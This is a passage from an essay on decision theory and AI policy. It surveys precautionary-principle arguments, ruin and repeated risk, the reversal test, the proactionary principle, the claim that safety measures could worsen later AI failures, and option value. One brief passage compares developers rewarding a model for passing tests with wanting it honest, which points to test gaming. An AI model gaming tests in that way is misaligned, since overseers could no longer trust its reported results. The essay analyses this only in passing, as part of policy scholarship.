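Γ-maximin is thus a more flexible kind of caution, since it gives the same answer as expected value when only one probability is credible and the same answer as maximin when every probability is. Stewart suggests removing the options that are not E-admissible and then using Γ-maximin to choose among the rest. This would stop officials from adopting, in the name of caution, a policy that is not the best under any credible estimate. Paul Bartha and his co-authors propose almost the reverse, avoiding catastrophe first and then maximising expected value among the remaining options. With estimates of 1 to 10 percent, Stewart's method leads to slowing down, while theirs leads to stopping if a loss of 10 counts as a catastrophe.

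With these methods, people argue partly about which estimates are credible. If a pessimist gets an estimate of 60 percent included, the recommended policy can change from a slowdown to a stop, unless an optimist gets that estimate removed.

Lara Buchak's *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) separates two reasons for giving bad outcomes extra weight. One is ambiguity aversion, deciding pessimistically because the probabilities are unclear. The other is risk avoidance, paying more attention to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are clear. If researchers established that the chance of an AI disaster was exactly 2 percent, people who favored extra caution in AI policy only because of ambiguity would lose their reason for it, but risk avoiders would keep theirs.

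### The argument from ruin

So far the government has made its choice only once. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that this way of thinking is dangerous when the worst outcome is ruin, a loss from which a system cannot recover, such as a gambler losing everything or a species going extinct. A person who takes a small risk of ruin, survives, and keeps taking it for the same reason will eventually be ruined.

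If the risk of ruin is 1 percent each time, the chance of surviving 100 times is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. After 500 times it is below 1 percent. Even a risk of one in 10,000, which Taleb and colleagues mention, makes ruin as likely as not after about 6,900 repetitions.

A good argument against judging each AI model in isolation is that a company that accepts a 1 percent chance of extinction from one model will have the same reason to accept it from the next. To keep the total risk from 100 models to 1 percent, companies would have to keep the risk from each to about one in 10,000.

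But the calculation applies only if each exposure brings a new, independent danger, the danger does not shrink much, and the exposures continue. If the first model has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction and each later model has half the chance of the one before, the total risk never exceeds 2 percent. The total can also stay low if all the models share one possible flaw. If there is a 1 percent chance that every company's alignment method fails in the same way on the first powerful model, and no danger otherwise, the chance of surviving all 100 models is 99 percent.

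AI development has features of each case. Developers learn from their mistakes, which should reduce the danger, but they also build more capable systems, which may increase it. Repeated exposure reasonably describes a long race in which several companies keep releasing stronger models with new weaknesses, but it does not fit a single transition to superintelligence well, because after that people either have a safe system that helps protect them or have lost control.

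Taleb and colleagues also claim that the harm of ruin is infinite because the destruction lasts forever. If so, no finite benefit could compensate for even a tiny chance of it. This goes too far, because a billionth of infinity and half of infinity are both infinite. Someone who reasons this way can't explain why a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is better than a one-in-two chance.

Taleb and colleagues apply the precautionary principle only to harm that is systemic and irreversible. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops because they think the effects could spread globally, but they consider the harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited. They also treat some natural risks as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence, or for a world that has banned it.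 Their calculation of how repeated risks accumulate is useful even without treating ruin as infinitely bad.

### Is a precautionary rule incoherent?

A precautionary rule may forbid any serious increase in the chance of a catastrophe, whatever the benefits. The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that such a rule is incoherent. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the argument before criticising it. Peterson's rule compares two options that could lead to equally bad catastrophes whose chances are not negligible. If one option is sufficiently more likely to lead to its catastrophe, people should prefer the other. Peterson proved that nobody can combine this rule with all of the following:

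- Dominance: if one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, people should not prefer the other.
- Total order: people can rank any two options, and anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- The Archimedean condition: a change in the chances of ordinary outcomes can exactly offset some change in the chance of a catastrophe.

H. Orri Stefánsson, in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves a stronger result with fewer assumptions. From total order he keeps transitivity, which requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. He also assumes that a large enough ordinary benefit can outweigh some small increase in danger. He notes, for example, that most people welcome AI research for its benefits even when they know about its existential risks.

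Stefánsson's proof combines small increases in risk into a large one. Suppose a government refuses any policy that raises the chance of extinction by a full percentage point, whatever the benefit, but accepts an increase of a tenth of a point in return for curing a major disease. A company proposes ten models in a row, each of which adds a tenth of a point and cures another major disease. The government prefers having one model to having none, two to one, and so on up to ten. By transitivity, it prefers ten models to none. But ten models add a full percentage point, so its rule also requires it to prefer none to ten, which is a contradiction. The numbers are only for illustration, since the proof needs only judgements about what is more likely.

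Boyer-Kassem accepts the logic of Peterson's theorem but disputes the premises. One objection is that people can apply the theorem only after listing the possible outcomes, and precaution may matter most when they can't. Nobody who approved chlorofluorocarbons listed ozone damage as a possible effect. Another is that the Archimedean condition assumes ordinary benefits can compensate for a catastrophe, which a defender of precaution denies.

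He also argues that Peterson's rule is a bad version of precaution because it considers only the most likely way for each option to go wrong. He imagines a team that can repair a leaking nuclear plant in two ways. With invented numbers, the first method kills the team in one scenario, which has a probability of 10 percent. The second kills them in five different scenarios, each with a probability of 4 percent, for a total of 20 percent. A manager who follows Peterson's rule and considers a difference of six percentage points sufficient would choose the second method, because its most likely fatal scenario has a probability of 4 percent instead of 10 percent.

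Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, replied that he could answer each objection, and Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, defended the objections. Stewart has since proved a version of Peterson's result that also covers cases where people can't compare some of the probabilities or values. It requires only that a sufficiently more dangerous option is acceptable in at least one case. This answers the objection that Peterson needs precise trade-offs. But it also supports Boyer-Kassem's diagnosis that the rule and the trade-offs are simply opposed, since a rule that never allows such an option obviously conflicts with accepting one.

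Defenders of the rule can avoid the contradiction by refusing every trade-off that involves a realistic chance of catastrophe, but few people would accept that. They could also replace the rule with a fixed limit, such as forbidding any policy with more than a 1 percent chance of extinction. Stefánsson shows that this version satisfies transitivity but can allow two policies separately and forbid them together. Two AI models that each carry a 0.6 percent chance would both pass, but a decision to allow both would fail because the total is about 1.2 percent, even if the models don't affect each other. A regulator who approves models one at a time could therefore exceed the limit even though each approval complied with it. To prevent this, the regulator would have to consider in advance every model that anyone might submit.

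Stefánsson limits these results to precaution as a rule for choosing between risky policies when people can judge at least some outcomes to be more likely than others. The results do not affect precaution as a standard of evidence or as a rule for choosing decision methods, and they don't apply when people can't compare likelihoods at all. They also don't count against someone who gives extinction a very large but finite negative value, because that person counts the danger from each of the ten models and so does not overlook the accumulated danger.

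### Tiny chances of vast harm

A very large negative value also causes trouble when its probability is tiny. Suppose the losses in the dangerous column of the original table are 10 million times as large, so that racing leads to −1,000,000,000 and slowing to −100,000,000. Stopping has the highest expected value once the chance of danger exceeds about one in ten million. People almost sure that the danger was imaginary would still have to give up all the benefits of further development. Anyone could also win an argument by describing an even larger harm, because the described harm can grow faster than the listener's doubt.

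Some regulators deal with this by ignoring risks below a certain probability, a practice known as the *de minimis* principle. It keeps far-fetched stories from blocking every decision, but it fails when small risks add up. A hundred independent risks of one in a million make a total risk of about one in 10,000.

Gardiner also requires that a threat be realistic. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to agree that precaution needs a realistic possibility, not a far-fetched fantasy. Under Resnik's standard, a realistic threat can have scientific arguments behind it and still be extremely improbable. The test therefore excludes stories that someone has just made up, but it doesn't settle how much people should sacrifice to avoid a well-supported danger with a one-in-a-million probability.

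Arguments about extinction used to rely more on such numbers. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that the future might contain so many people that reducing the chance of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth more than saving a billion lives. Most people who now argue for restraint on AI, including Yudkowsky and Irving, claim a far greater danger. If they can make their estimates credible, they have a strong case on ordinary expected value.

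Even the median superforecaster's estimate in the 2022 tournament, 0.38 percent, is about one in 260. To get to a meeting sooner, few people would board a plane with a one in 260 chance of crashing. A critic who thinks the true figure is one in a billion seriously disagrees with the forecasters about the evidence, not about how to handle tiny probabilities.

A particular measure may have only a tiny chance of preventing extinction, even when the chance of extinction is not tiny. If the chance of extinction is 5 percent, a safety rule in one small country might reduce it by only one in a billion, and the case for that rule as a protection against extinction would again rest on the enormous value of the future. An international agreement covering every major developer might reduce the danger by whole percentage points if it worked. Advocates of a measure therefore have to estimate how much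 it would reduce the danger, as well as how large the danger is.

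## When both enhancement and restraint carry unknown risks

A measure that reduces one danger may create others, and people may know just as little about those. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that this makes a strong precautionary principle useless because it "leads in no direction at all", which is worse than leading to an expensive decision.

### A rule that forbids every option

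The rule Sunstein criticises requires regulation whenever something poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation costs a lot. The risk needs only minimal scientific plausibility.

Regulation also poses possible risks. It can deprive people of life-saving things such as new drugs, or lead them to replace one hazard with another. In 2001, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency said that the cost of removing arsenic had forced some water companies to close, and that their customers had dug wells with even worse water. The precautionary rule therefore forbids both the activity and its regulation, which leaves a government that follows it with no permitted option.

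Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they see only some of the risks. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, and they assume that nature is benign and that danger comes from human interference. They judge a risk by how easily they can think of an example, and they dwell on how bad an outcome would be without asking how likely it is. They also look at one problem at a time and miss a regulation's effects elsewhere.

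In debates about AI, these habits don't all favour restraint. If an AI system killed someone, the news would name the victim, while nobody could identify the people who died because a company never developed a drug. But nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so people who judge risks by remembered examples will tend to underrate the risk of one.

### What restraint on AI might cause

If a government stops its companies from training any model more capable than today's, patients may wait longer for cures. Defenders may lack tools that would have found security holes before criminals did. A less careful company abroad may build the system that a careful one at home gave up. All three harms are plausible, so under the strong rule the government must not impose the restriction.

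According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common reply to Sunstein is that he assumes, without saying so, that any risk at all triggers the precautionary principle and that the risks of acting and of not acting are usually about equal. But most versions of the principle apply only to severe harm, and past cases suggest that the two sides are seldom balanced.

If the precautionary rule applies only to extinction, some objections to restraining AI no longer count. A delayed cure for heart disease would not weigh against a restriction, however many people it would have saved. But a restriction that let a careless company take over from a careful one could make extinction more likely, so that objection applies even under the narrowest harm condition. Delaying better defences against an engineered plague might also matter for survival.

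It also matters whether a lost opportunity counts as a harm. *Constraints on the Precautionary Principle and the Problem of Uncertainty* (2017) says that counting lost opportunities as harms could be devastating for the principle. Any expensive precaution uses money that could have saved lives elsewhere, so the principle would also weigh against the precaution itself. Leaving lost opportunities out avoids this problem, but then a regulator could ignore people who die for lack of a cure.

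Some philosophers try to choose between these risks by saying that causing harm is worse than failing to do good. On this view, it is worse to build an AI that kills people than to fail to build one that would have saved them. Steel replies that a regulation is also an act. If it kills people, the government has caused harm in order to protect people, and protecting people is supposed to be the weaker duty.

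The political philosopher Simon Caney makes a more promising distinction in the case of climate change, where the people who benefit from taking the risk are mostly not the ones who would suffer from it. AI companies similarly expose everyone to danger, including people who never agreed to it and would see little of the profit. The comparison is imperfect, because a cure for cancer developed with AI could benefit almost anyone. The philosopher Christian Munthe points out that Steel largely leaves such ethical questions aside.

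In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs reads the strong principle as shifting the burden of proof to firms, not as requiring the elimination of all risk or ignoring trade-offs. A government can shift that burden without contradiction, but it still has to decide whether the people who propose a restriction must also study its side effects.

### Does Steel's repair work?

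Steel's solution is to use only versions of the principle that don't rule out the remedies they recommend, and to prefer the cheapest remedy those versions allow. He applies this to climate change, which he calls a possible catastrophe because it could severely harm many millions of people. An effective carbon tax might reduce world output by 1 to 3.5 percent by 2050, and he sees little reason to think that this would be catastrophic. A rule against plausible catastrophes therefore supports the tax without also forbidding it.

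In a review of Steel's book, Manson objects that Steel never defines "catastrophe". It is unclear how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one, or how bad a harm must be to count as either.

If severe harm to many millions counts as a catastrophe, then a long delay to a cure for cancer could be one too, and the same rule would forbid both building superintelligence and banning it. Someone who defines catastrophe as extinction avoids that problem, but still has to address the danger from the careless company abroad. An agreement among all the countries able to build superintelligence would mostly remove that danger, so it might pass Steel's test where a pause by one country fails. Critics could reply that enforcing the agreement might lead to war, and its defenders would then need evidence that war is less plausible than the danger from AI.

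Steel's principle can disagree with cost-benefit analysis, as an invented example shows. Suppose a disaster has probability *p* and would cost 1,000 units. Audits of AI companies cost 1 unit and halve the danger, while a speed limit on development costs 5 and eliminates it. Audits prevent an expected loss of 500*p*, so they are worthwhile if *p* is above 0.2 percent. The speed limit costs 4 more and prevents a further 500*p*, so it is better than audits if *p* is above 0.8 percent. Suppose also that officials have set a safety target that only the speed limit meets, and that the limit could not plausibly cause a catastrophe.

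| Chance of disaster | Cost-benefit analysis | Steel's principle |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2% | Do nothing | Speed limit |
| 0.2% to 0.8% | Audits | Speed limit |
| Above 0.8% | Speed limit | Speed limit |

An official who follows Steel doesn't need to know *p*, provided that the danger is plausible, which is an advantage when nobody knows *p*. But it also means that the official would accept the speed limit's drawbacks even if the danger turned out to be tiny.

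Steel's principle still leaves costs to be weighed. It would recommend audits if officials accepted a target that audits could meet, and it is hard to choose a target sensibly without considering what each one costs. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson suspects that further exceptions for small risks would bring the principle too close to ordinary expected value for its supporters. Steel told him that he reads the paper's proofs as showing which standard conditions on rational choice a defender of precaution must reject. Steel can therefore avoid both contradiction and cost-benefit analysis, but only by giving up some conditions that many people find reasonable.

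Manson also worries about counting the same danger several times. Steel wants caution in how scientists judge evidence, in how governments choose decision methods, and in the rule that regulators apply. Suppose the people who test an AI model treat it as ten times as dangerous as their results suggest, the regulator adds another tenfold margin, and the legislature has already built one into the law. The danger then looks a thousand times as large as the results suggest, although nobody meant to exaggerate it more than tenfold. To prevent this, each has to say how much caution they have added.

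### The reversal test

Philosophers face the same difficulty in the ethics of enhancement, which means raising the cognitive power of a human or artificial mind above its present level. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) imagine a medically safe and affordable way to make people more intelligent. Nobody can predict its long-run effects on society, and even someone who could might not know whether they were good overall. People therefore have to rely partly on intuition, which may be biased.

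Bostrom and Ord are concerned with status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. One of their examples is a survey of two groups of California electricity customers, one with reliable service and one with cheaper, less reliable service. Both chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred their current service and 5.7 percent chose the other group's. In the group with less reliable service, 58.3 percent preferred their current service and only 5.8 percent chose the reliable one.

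The reversal test is a way to look for this bias:

1. Someone says that increasing a quantity, such as human intelligence, would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask whether decreasing it would also be bad.
3. If they say yes, they are claiming that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse.
4. Ask them why. Few of the possible levels are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were.
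5. If they have no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

The US President's Council on Bioethics came close to applying the reversal test to its many doubts about extending human life. It considered whether lives might already be too long, and said it would not want to shorten them. Bostrom and Ord complain that it dropped the subject there, without explaining why both longer and shorter lives would be worse.

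Failing the test is not proof of a mistake, and Bostrom and Ord discuss four kinds of answer that can succeed:

- Evolution may have found the best level. The human heart is probably about the right size for the body, because natural selection would have removed people with much larger or smaller ones.
- The change itself may cost too much. The metric system is better than American units, but switching might not be worth the trouble.
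- The possible losses may outweigh the possible gains. Uncertainty alone is not enough, because results can also be better than anyone expected.
- A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever anyone chooses. On that view, there may be no reason to create more intelligent people, and a radical enhancement might replace an existing person with someone else.

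They think none of these answers justifies opposing a moderate increase in human intelligence. On the third, they imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen science, poetry or humour. This is a reminder that unknown consequences can be wonderful, but it is less reassuring about AI, because the tribe's own members become more intelligent, whereas a superintelligence would be a different mind that might not share its benefits with people.

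### The double reversal test

Someone can pass the reversal test by pointing to the difficulty or danger of making any change. Bostrom and Ord therefore add a second test, which starts with an imagined disaster. A poison enters the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Most people would say everyone should have the therapy.

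Years later, the poison is about to disappear. Because the therapy is permanent, people will become more intelligent than they were before the disaster. Almost nobody would say they should add new poison to the water to prevent this. But leaving the water alone has the same result as if healthy people had used the therapy in the first place. Anyone who accepts that result after the disaster has a strong reason to accept the enhancement without one.

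The example works because it separates two things people may mean by the status quo. One is the present level of intelligence, which the therapy preserves. The other is the result of not intervening, in which case intelligence rises once the poison is gone. Someone who objected to the higher level itself would have to recommend adding more poison to prevent that rise.

Clarke (2016) argues that the original test needs modifying, that people can justify a preference for the status quo in a way Bostrom and Ord fail to recognise, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think. Nebel (2015) offers another reply, drawing on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that people can have reason to keep a valuable thing they already have even if they could replace it with something somewhat better. Nebel argues that someone who believes this may favour the status quo without being biased.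 This is plausible for an old building or a friendship, but weaker when keeping the status quo means that people go on dying of diseases that others could cure.

Societies adapt to the current level of a trait, which can make that level a local optimum. Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller might do no good, because people have designed clothes, buildings and vehicles for their present height.

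### Is today's pace about right?

The reversal test is weak when applied to AI capability. Most people who oppose superintelligence don't want to delete today's models, so they think that both much more and much less capability would be worse. This doesn't commit them to the view that today's level is the best possible, since the best level could be anywhere between today's models and superintelligence. Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less conclusive for very large changes.

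The test is more useful for the pace of progress, which can change by small amounts. Anyone who rejects both speeding up and slowing down has to explain why today's pace is about right. That would be surprising, because nobody chose it for its safety. The pace results from investment, chip supply, competition between companies and, increasingly, the use of AI to develop AI, and it keeps changing. By METR's estimate, Anthropic's models have improved almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before, so anyone who thought the earlier pace was ideal should now want to slow down or explain why the faster pace is now better.

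The double reversal test can support either speeding up or slowing down AI progress. Suppose a chip shortage is about to halve the pace of progress, and someone wants governments to subsidise chip factories to make up for it. When the shortage ends, the extra factories will make progress faster than it was originally. If this person would keep them running, they have a reason to favour speeding up progress today.

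Suppose that AI doubles the pace of progress, and someone wants a speed limit that cancels the doubling. Later, good ideas become so scarce that the acceleration disappears, and the speed limit leaves progress at half its original pace. If this person would keep the limit, they have a reason to favour slowing down today.

Many people would oppose both the subsidy and the speed limit. They want governments to leave the industry alone, whatever pace results. They may have good reasons, since a speed limit is difficult to enforce and gives officials a lot of power. But those reasons, like the cost of switching to the metric system, concern the difficulty of making a change and don't show that the existing pace is right.

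### Why evolution is a poor guide to machines

In 2009, Bostrom and the researcher Anders Sandberg developed the argument from evolution into a rule of thumb for human enhancement. If a change would be so beneficial, they ask, why have people not already evolved that way? They accept three kinds of answer:

- The trade-offs have changed. A larger brain uses more energy, which mattered when people often starved, and a larger head made birth more dangerous before doctors could perform caesareans.
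- Evolution favours reproduction, while people also value happiness, knowledge and kindness.
- Evolution could not get there. It works by small steps, and a useful trait may need several changes at once.

An enhancement is more promising when there is a good explanation for why evolution hasn't already produced it. Without one, the change probably has a hidden drawback.

Natural selection has tested the human body over a very long time, which is a reason to be careful about altering it. This reason applies poorly to AI, because a language model has no comparable record. Developers select its behaviour over months, partly by its scores on tests, and change the design for the next model. So there is no general reason to think that an AI system is near its best form, or that making it more capable will upset a well-tested balance.

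Parts of the idea still apply. Developers can want a system to be honest but reward it for passing tests, much as people want to be happy but evolution selects for reproduction. People also evolved in a world without machines more intelligent than they are. Bostrom and Ord mention the human taste for sugar, which was useful when food was scarce but is harmful when chocolate is always nearby. Human judgement about whom to trust could fail in a similar way with AI.

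### More intelligence without better morals

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that human cognitive enhancement could be catastrophic even if it worked perfectly. They observe that it is easier to harm people than to help them. One person with a weapon can kill many others, but rarely has the chance to save as many. As science advances, smaller and smaller groups become able to do enormous damage. Enhancement would speed up science and give more people the ability to use it, including the few who want to kill as many as possible.

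As an invented example, suppose one person in a million would start a deadly plague if they could. In a population of 8 billion, that is 8,000 people. If one person in 100,000 has the necessary ability, and ability is unrelated to malice, the expected number who have both is 0.08. If enhancement gives the ability to one person in 100, the expected number rises to 80. Only one of them would have to succeed to start a plague, even if almost everyone became wiser.

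Persson and Savulescu conclude that research on moral enhancement, such as ways to strengthen altruism and a sense of justice, is urgent. Until that research succeeds, they argue, faster scientific progress makes things worse in one respect. Elizabeth Fenton replied in 2010 that without cognitive enhancement, people might never make the scientific progress that moral enhancement needs. Bostrom and Ord had earlier pointed out that more intelligent people might be better at stopping pandemics and noticing dangers that nobody yet understands.

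The same disagreement is central to AI safety. People who want alignment to come before further capability hold a position similar to Persson and Savulescu's, while people who hope that advanced AI will solve alignment are closer to Fenton. AI also gives people dangerous abilities without changing their brains. Developers can train a model to refuse to help create a plague, which nobody can do with a human expert. But a malicious user needs only one capable model that will help.

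### The proactionary principle

Max More, a philosopher and transhumanist, proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as an alternative to precaution. He started from the value of people's freedom to innovate and argued that anyone who wants to restrict a technology should bear the burden of proof, rely on science instead of public fears, and count the opportunities the restriction would destroy. In his view, restrictions should be proportionate to the likelihood and size of the harm, and decision-makers should judge natural and technological risks by the same standards and deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones.

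Max More corrects several of the habits Cass Sunstein describes. A regulator who follows More can't ignore missing cures or assume that nature is safe. His preference for addressing proven threats first is sensible for most technologies, because people can usually see early harm and respond. But no one can prove that a technology will cause extinction before it does, so a regulator who always puts proven threats first may never address that threat.

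The strong form of the proactionary principle has the same weakness as strong precaution. If nobody may restrict AI until they have proved that the restriction will do more good than harm, lack of evidence will always favour the developer. Max More's version is milder. He asks for proportionality and attention to expected value, which brings the principle close to cost-benefit analysis with a presumption in favour of innovation.

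### Could safety measures make a later failure worse?

Even if AI is dangerous, making it safer may not help. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) compare AI with a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet above the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. Without it, she will soon fall and break a few bones, but with it she will climb higher before she falls, and may die. A friend who is sure of all this should not give her the chalk.

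Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will occur, by which they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be at the first failure, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, in expectation, by the time it first fails.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

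Suppose the power of AI doubles every year and the damage from a failure rises in proportion. A failure after three years does 8 units of damage. If safety measures postpone it to year six, it does 64. By this argument, people should not adopt the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising them doesn't make them more dangerous later.

The premise that failure is certain is the easiest to doubt, since the total danger can stay low if the chance of failure keeps shrinking fast enough. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety has to improve faster than the danger grows. If the chance of failure halves each year while the damage it would cause doubles, the expected damage stays the same. They also doubt that safety can keep improving, because it depends on people who make mistakes and because near-perfect control is much harder to achieve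 than destruction. Even if safety is usually ahead, a brief lapse could be disastrous when AI is very powerful.

This reply is weaker if there is a limit to how bad a failure can be. Cappelen and colleagues accept that once any fall would be fatal, falling from a higher cliff is no worse. They suggest that the harm from AI might have no such limit, since AI could torture people as well as kill them. But if extinction is the worst outcome and AI can already cause it, a safety measure that delays the failure by five years gives everyone five more years to live. The argument would then apply only to the period before AI can cause extinction.

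A different objection is that the size of the first failure is the wrong thing to measure. Cappelen and colleagues give an example in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If someone can save only the village, the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but the total falls from 432,000 deaths to 430,000. They agree that the size of the first attack is a poor guide in this case, but reply that the disasters may not be independent, since the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. Safer early AI might also attract more investment and bring the final disaster sooner.

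Whether it is right to prevent a small disaster depends partly on how people would respond to it. If an early failure would lead to strict controls, preventing it could be a mistake, but if companies would carry on as before, the deaths would achieve nothing. It is also hard to justify letting thousands of people die so that others might learn from it.

Other safety measures reduce the damage from a failure instead of preventing it. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary examples, such as antiviral drugs, unless these encourage faster development, but they warn that a measure could make the time of failure less predictable. If damage equals the square of the number of years before failure, a failure in year four causes 16 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year two or year six gives an expected damage of (4 + 36)/2 = 20. They concede, however, that handles fixed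 to a cliff might be a great idea, because a climber could both climb more safely and grab them as she fell. Secure backups of hospital and power systems might reduce the damage from an AI failure without making any model more powerful.

The strongest reason to resist the conclusion of Cappelen and colleagues' paper may be that it covers only some safety measures. A commenter on a LessWrong post about the paper objected that it overlooks the main measure that people like Yudkowsky propose, which is to stop. Stopping would keep AI capability at its current level. The paper does mention a ban on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of its argument, so a supporter of a pause could use the argument against safety work that helps companies sell stronger models.

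Another commenter, who works on alignment, accepted that the criticism applied to their own methods, but added that people seem to be rushing ahead without knowing of any promising way to align AI. If so, withholding safety measures would not keep AI weak for long, and the premise that AI needs those measures to become more powerful would be false.

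## Waiting in order to learn

Governments and companies can often put off a choice in the hope of knowing more later, instead of making it with what they know today.

Economists first analysed this possibility for wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible development, and Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. If planners leave a valley alone this year, they can still build on it next year, but once they have built on it they can't get the wilderness back. Leaving it alone therefore has an extra value, called option value, which is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Planners miss this value if they only compare the average benefits of the two options.

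Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate the argument by comparing a planner who will learn nothing before the next decision with one who will learn what the land is worth. The first has to pick the option that is better on average, while the second can wait and pick the option that turns out to be better, which on average does at least as well. Building now removes this advantage because it leaves nothing to decide later. So a planner who expects to learn should never be more willing to build now than one who doesn't, even if neither minds taking risks.

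Their example is a remote part of Mexico where searchers found a wild perennial relative of maize that is immune to several major viral diseases. Using partly invented figures, they put the expected future benefits at about $3.1 billion from developing the land and $0.8 billion from preserving it. Even so, preserving it has an option value of $328 million, so the planners should leave the land alone for now unless developing it would bring at least that much more in immediate benefits.

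### A worked example

Suppose a technology is worth 100 with probability 0.7 and −150 with probability 0.3, and nobody can undo it. Waiting a year shrinks the gain or loss by 10 percent.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 | 25 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, build | 0.9 × 25 | 22.5 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, build only if it is safe | 0.7 × 90 | 63 |

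The option value is 40.5, the difference between the last two rows. At the same yearly loss, waiting would still be better than building now if the truth took nine years to emerge, but not if it took ten.

This result depends on the three conditions that the OECD lists for option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If the builders could switch off a dangerous version after a year and limit the loss to 20, building now would be worth 70 − 6 = 64, slightly more than waiting. People must also be willing to act on what they learn. If competition would make a company build the technology whatever the study found, waiting a year would be worth 22.5.

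Any real study will be imperfect. Suppose a year's work catches a fraction *f* of the dangerous cases and never raises a false alarm. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × (1 − *f*) × 135 = 22.5 + 40.5*f*. This exceeds 25 if *f* is above about 6 percent, so even a poor study justifies the delay. If the damage stays at 150 instead of shrinking with the benefits, the study has to catch about 16 percent of the dangerous cases.

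False alarms reduce the value of waiting. If a study detected half the dangerous cases but also flagged 30 percent of the safe ones as dangerous, waiting would be worth about 23.9, and building now would be better.

The choice also depends on how likely the bad outcome is. If its chance is 3 percent instead of 30, building now is worth 92.5, while waiting for a perfect answer is worth 87.3. Someone who thinks the bad outcome is unlikely can therefore accept the theory of option value and still want to go ahead, unless the possible loss is much larger than 150, as most people would say it is for extinction.

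### When learning is a reason to relax

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) proved in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* that when people expect science to advance, it doesn't always mean they should hold back more.

In their model, people consume something that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage depends on how much has built up over two periods, as with greenhouse gases. They compare two societies that hold the same beliefs about the danger today, but one will learn more before the second period. The better-informed society can then cut back sharply if the news is bad and carry on if it is good. This makes its future better on average, which is a reason to worry less today. But its future also varies more because it depends so much on the news, which is a reason to build up a margin of safety now.

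People's preferences determine which effect is stronger. Let *v* be the well-being that people get from consumption. Risk aversion, the dislike of gambles, is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′. Prudence, the tendency to save more when the future becomes less certain, is *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″. For small risks, and for risks with only two possible levels of severity, the prospect of better information justifies more restraint today only if *P* is greater than 2*A*.

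Economists often assume that people are equally averse to risking a given proportion of their consumption, *c*, however much they consume. A single number, *γ*, then measures their risk aversion, with *A* = *γ*/*c* and *P* = (*γ* + 1)/*c*, so the condition holds only if *γ* is below 1. People would accept an even chance of doubling or halving their consumption if their *γ* is below 1 and refuse if it is above 1. Surprisingly, those who refuse should hold back less today because they expect to learn. Estimates of *γ* range from 0.1 to 100, so the theory doesn't settle whether people in general should hold back more or less.

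Irreversibility adds a reason for restraint. In one simulation, where *γ* is 0.5, better information reduces consumption today from 10 units to 4. Consumption falls below 2 units if people also can't remove the accumulated substance faster than it decays. When *γ* is 2, the two effects oppose each other, so more information can lead to more restraint or less.

The model suits AI harms that build up with use, such as a society slowly losing skills it has handed over to machines. For those harms, the expectation that scientists will know more in five years may be a reason to carry on for now and correct course later. The model suits a permanent loss of control less well, because there may be no later period in which to cut back. Arrow and Fisher's wild valley is a closer comparison for that danger.

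### Adopting a little at a time

Fisher and Hanemann's planner develops either all the land or none of it. *Information and the concept of option value* notes that some conclusions change when partial development is possible, and people can adopt AI in one industry before another.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors that can each switch to a new technology. The new technology improves faster than the old one, but it may have disastrous uses that nobody has discovered yet. If a disaster comes, some sectors can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how powerful the technology has become.

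The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm, and to speed up as years pass without one. Each such year is some evidence that no disaster is coming. In one numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 percent after 40.

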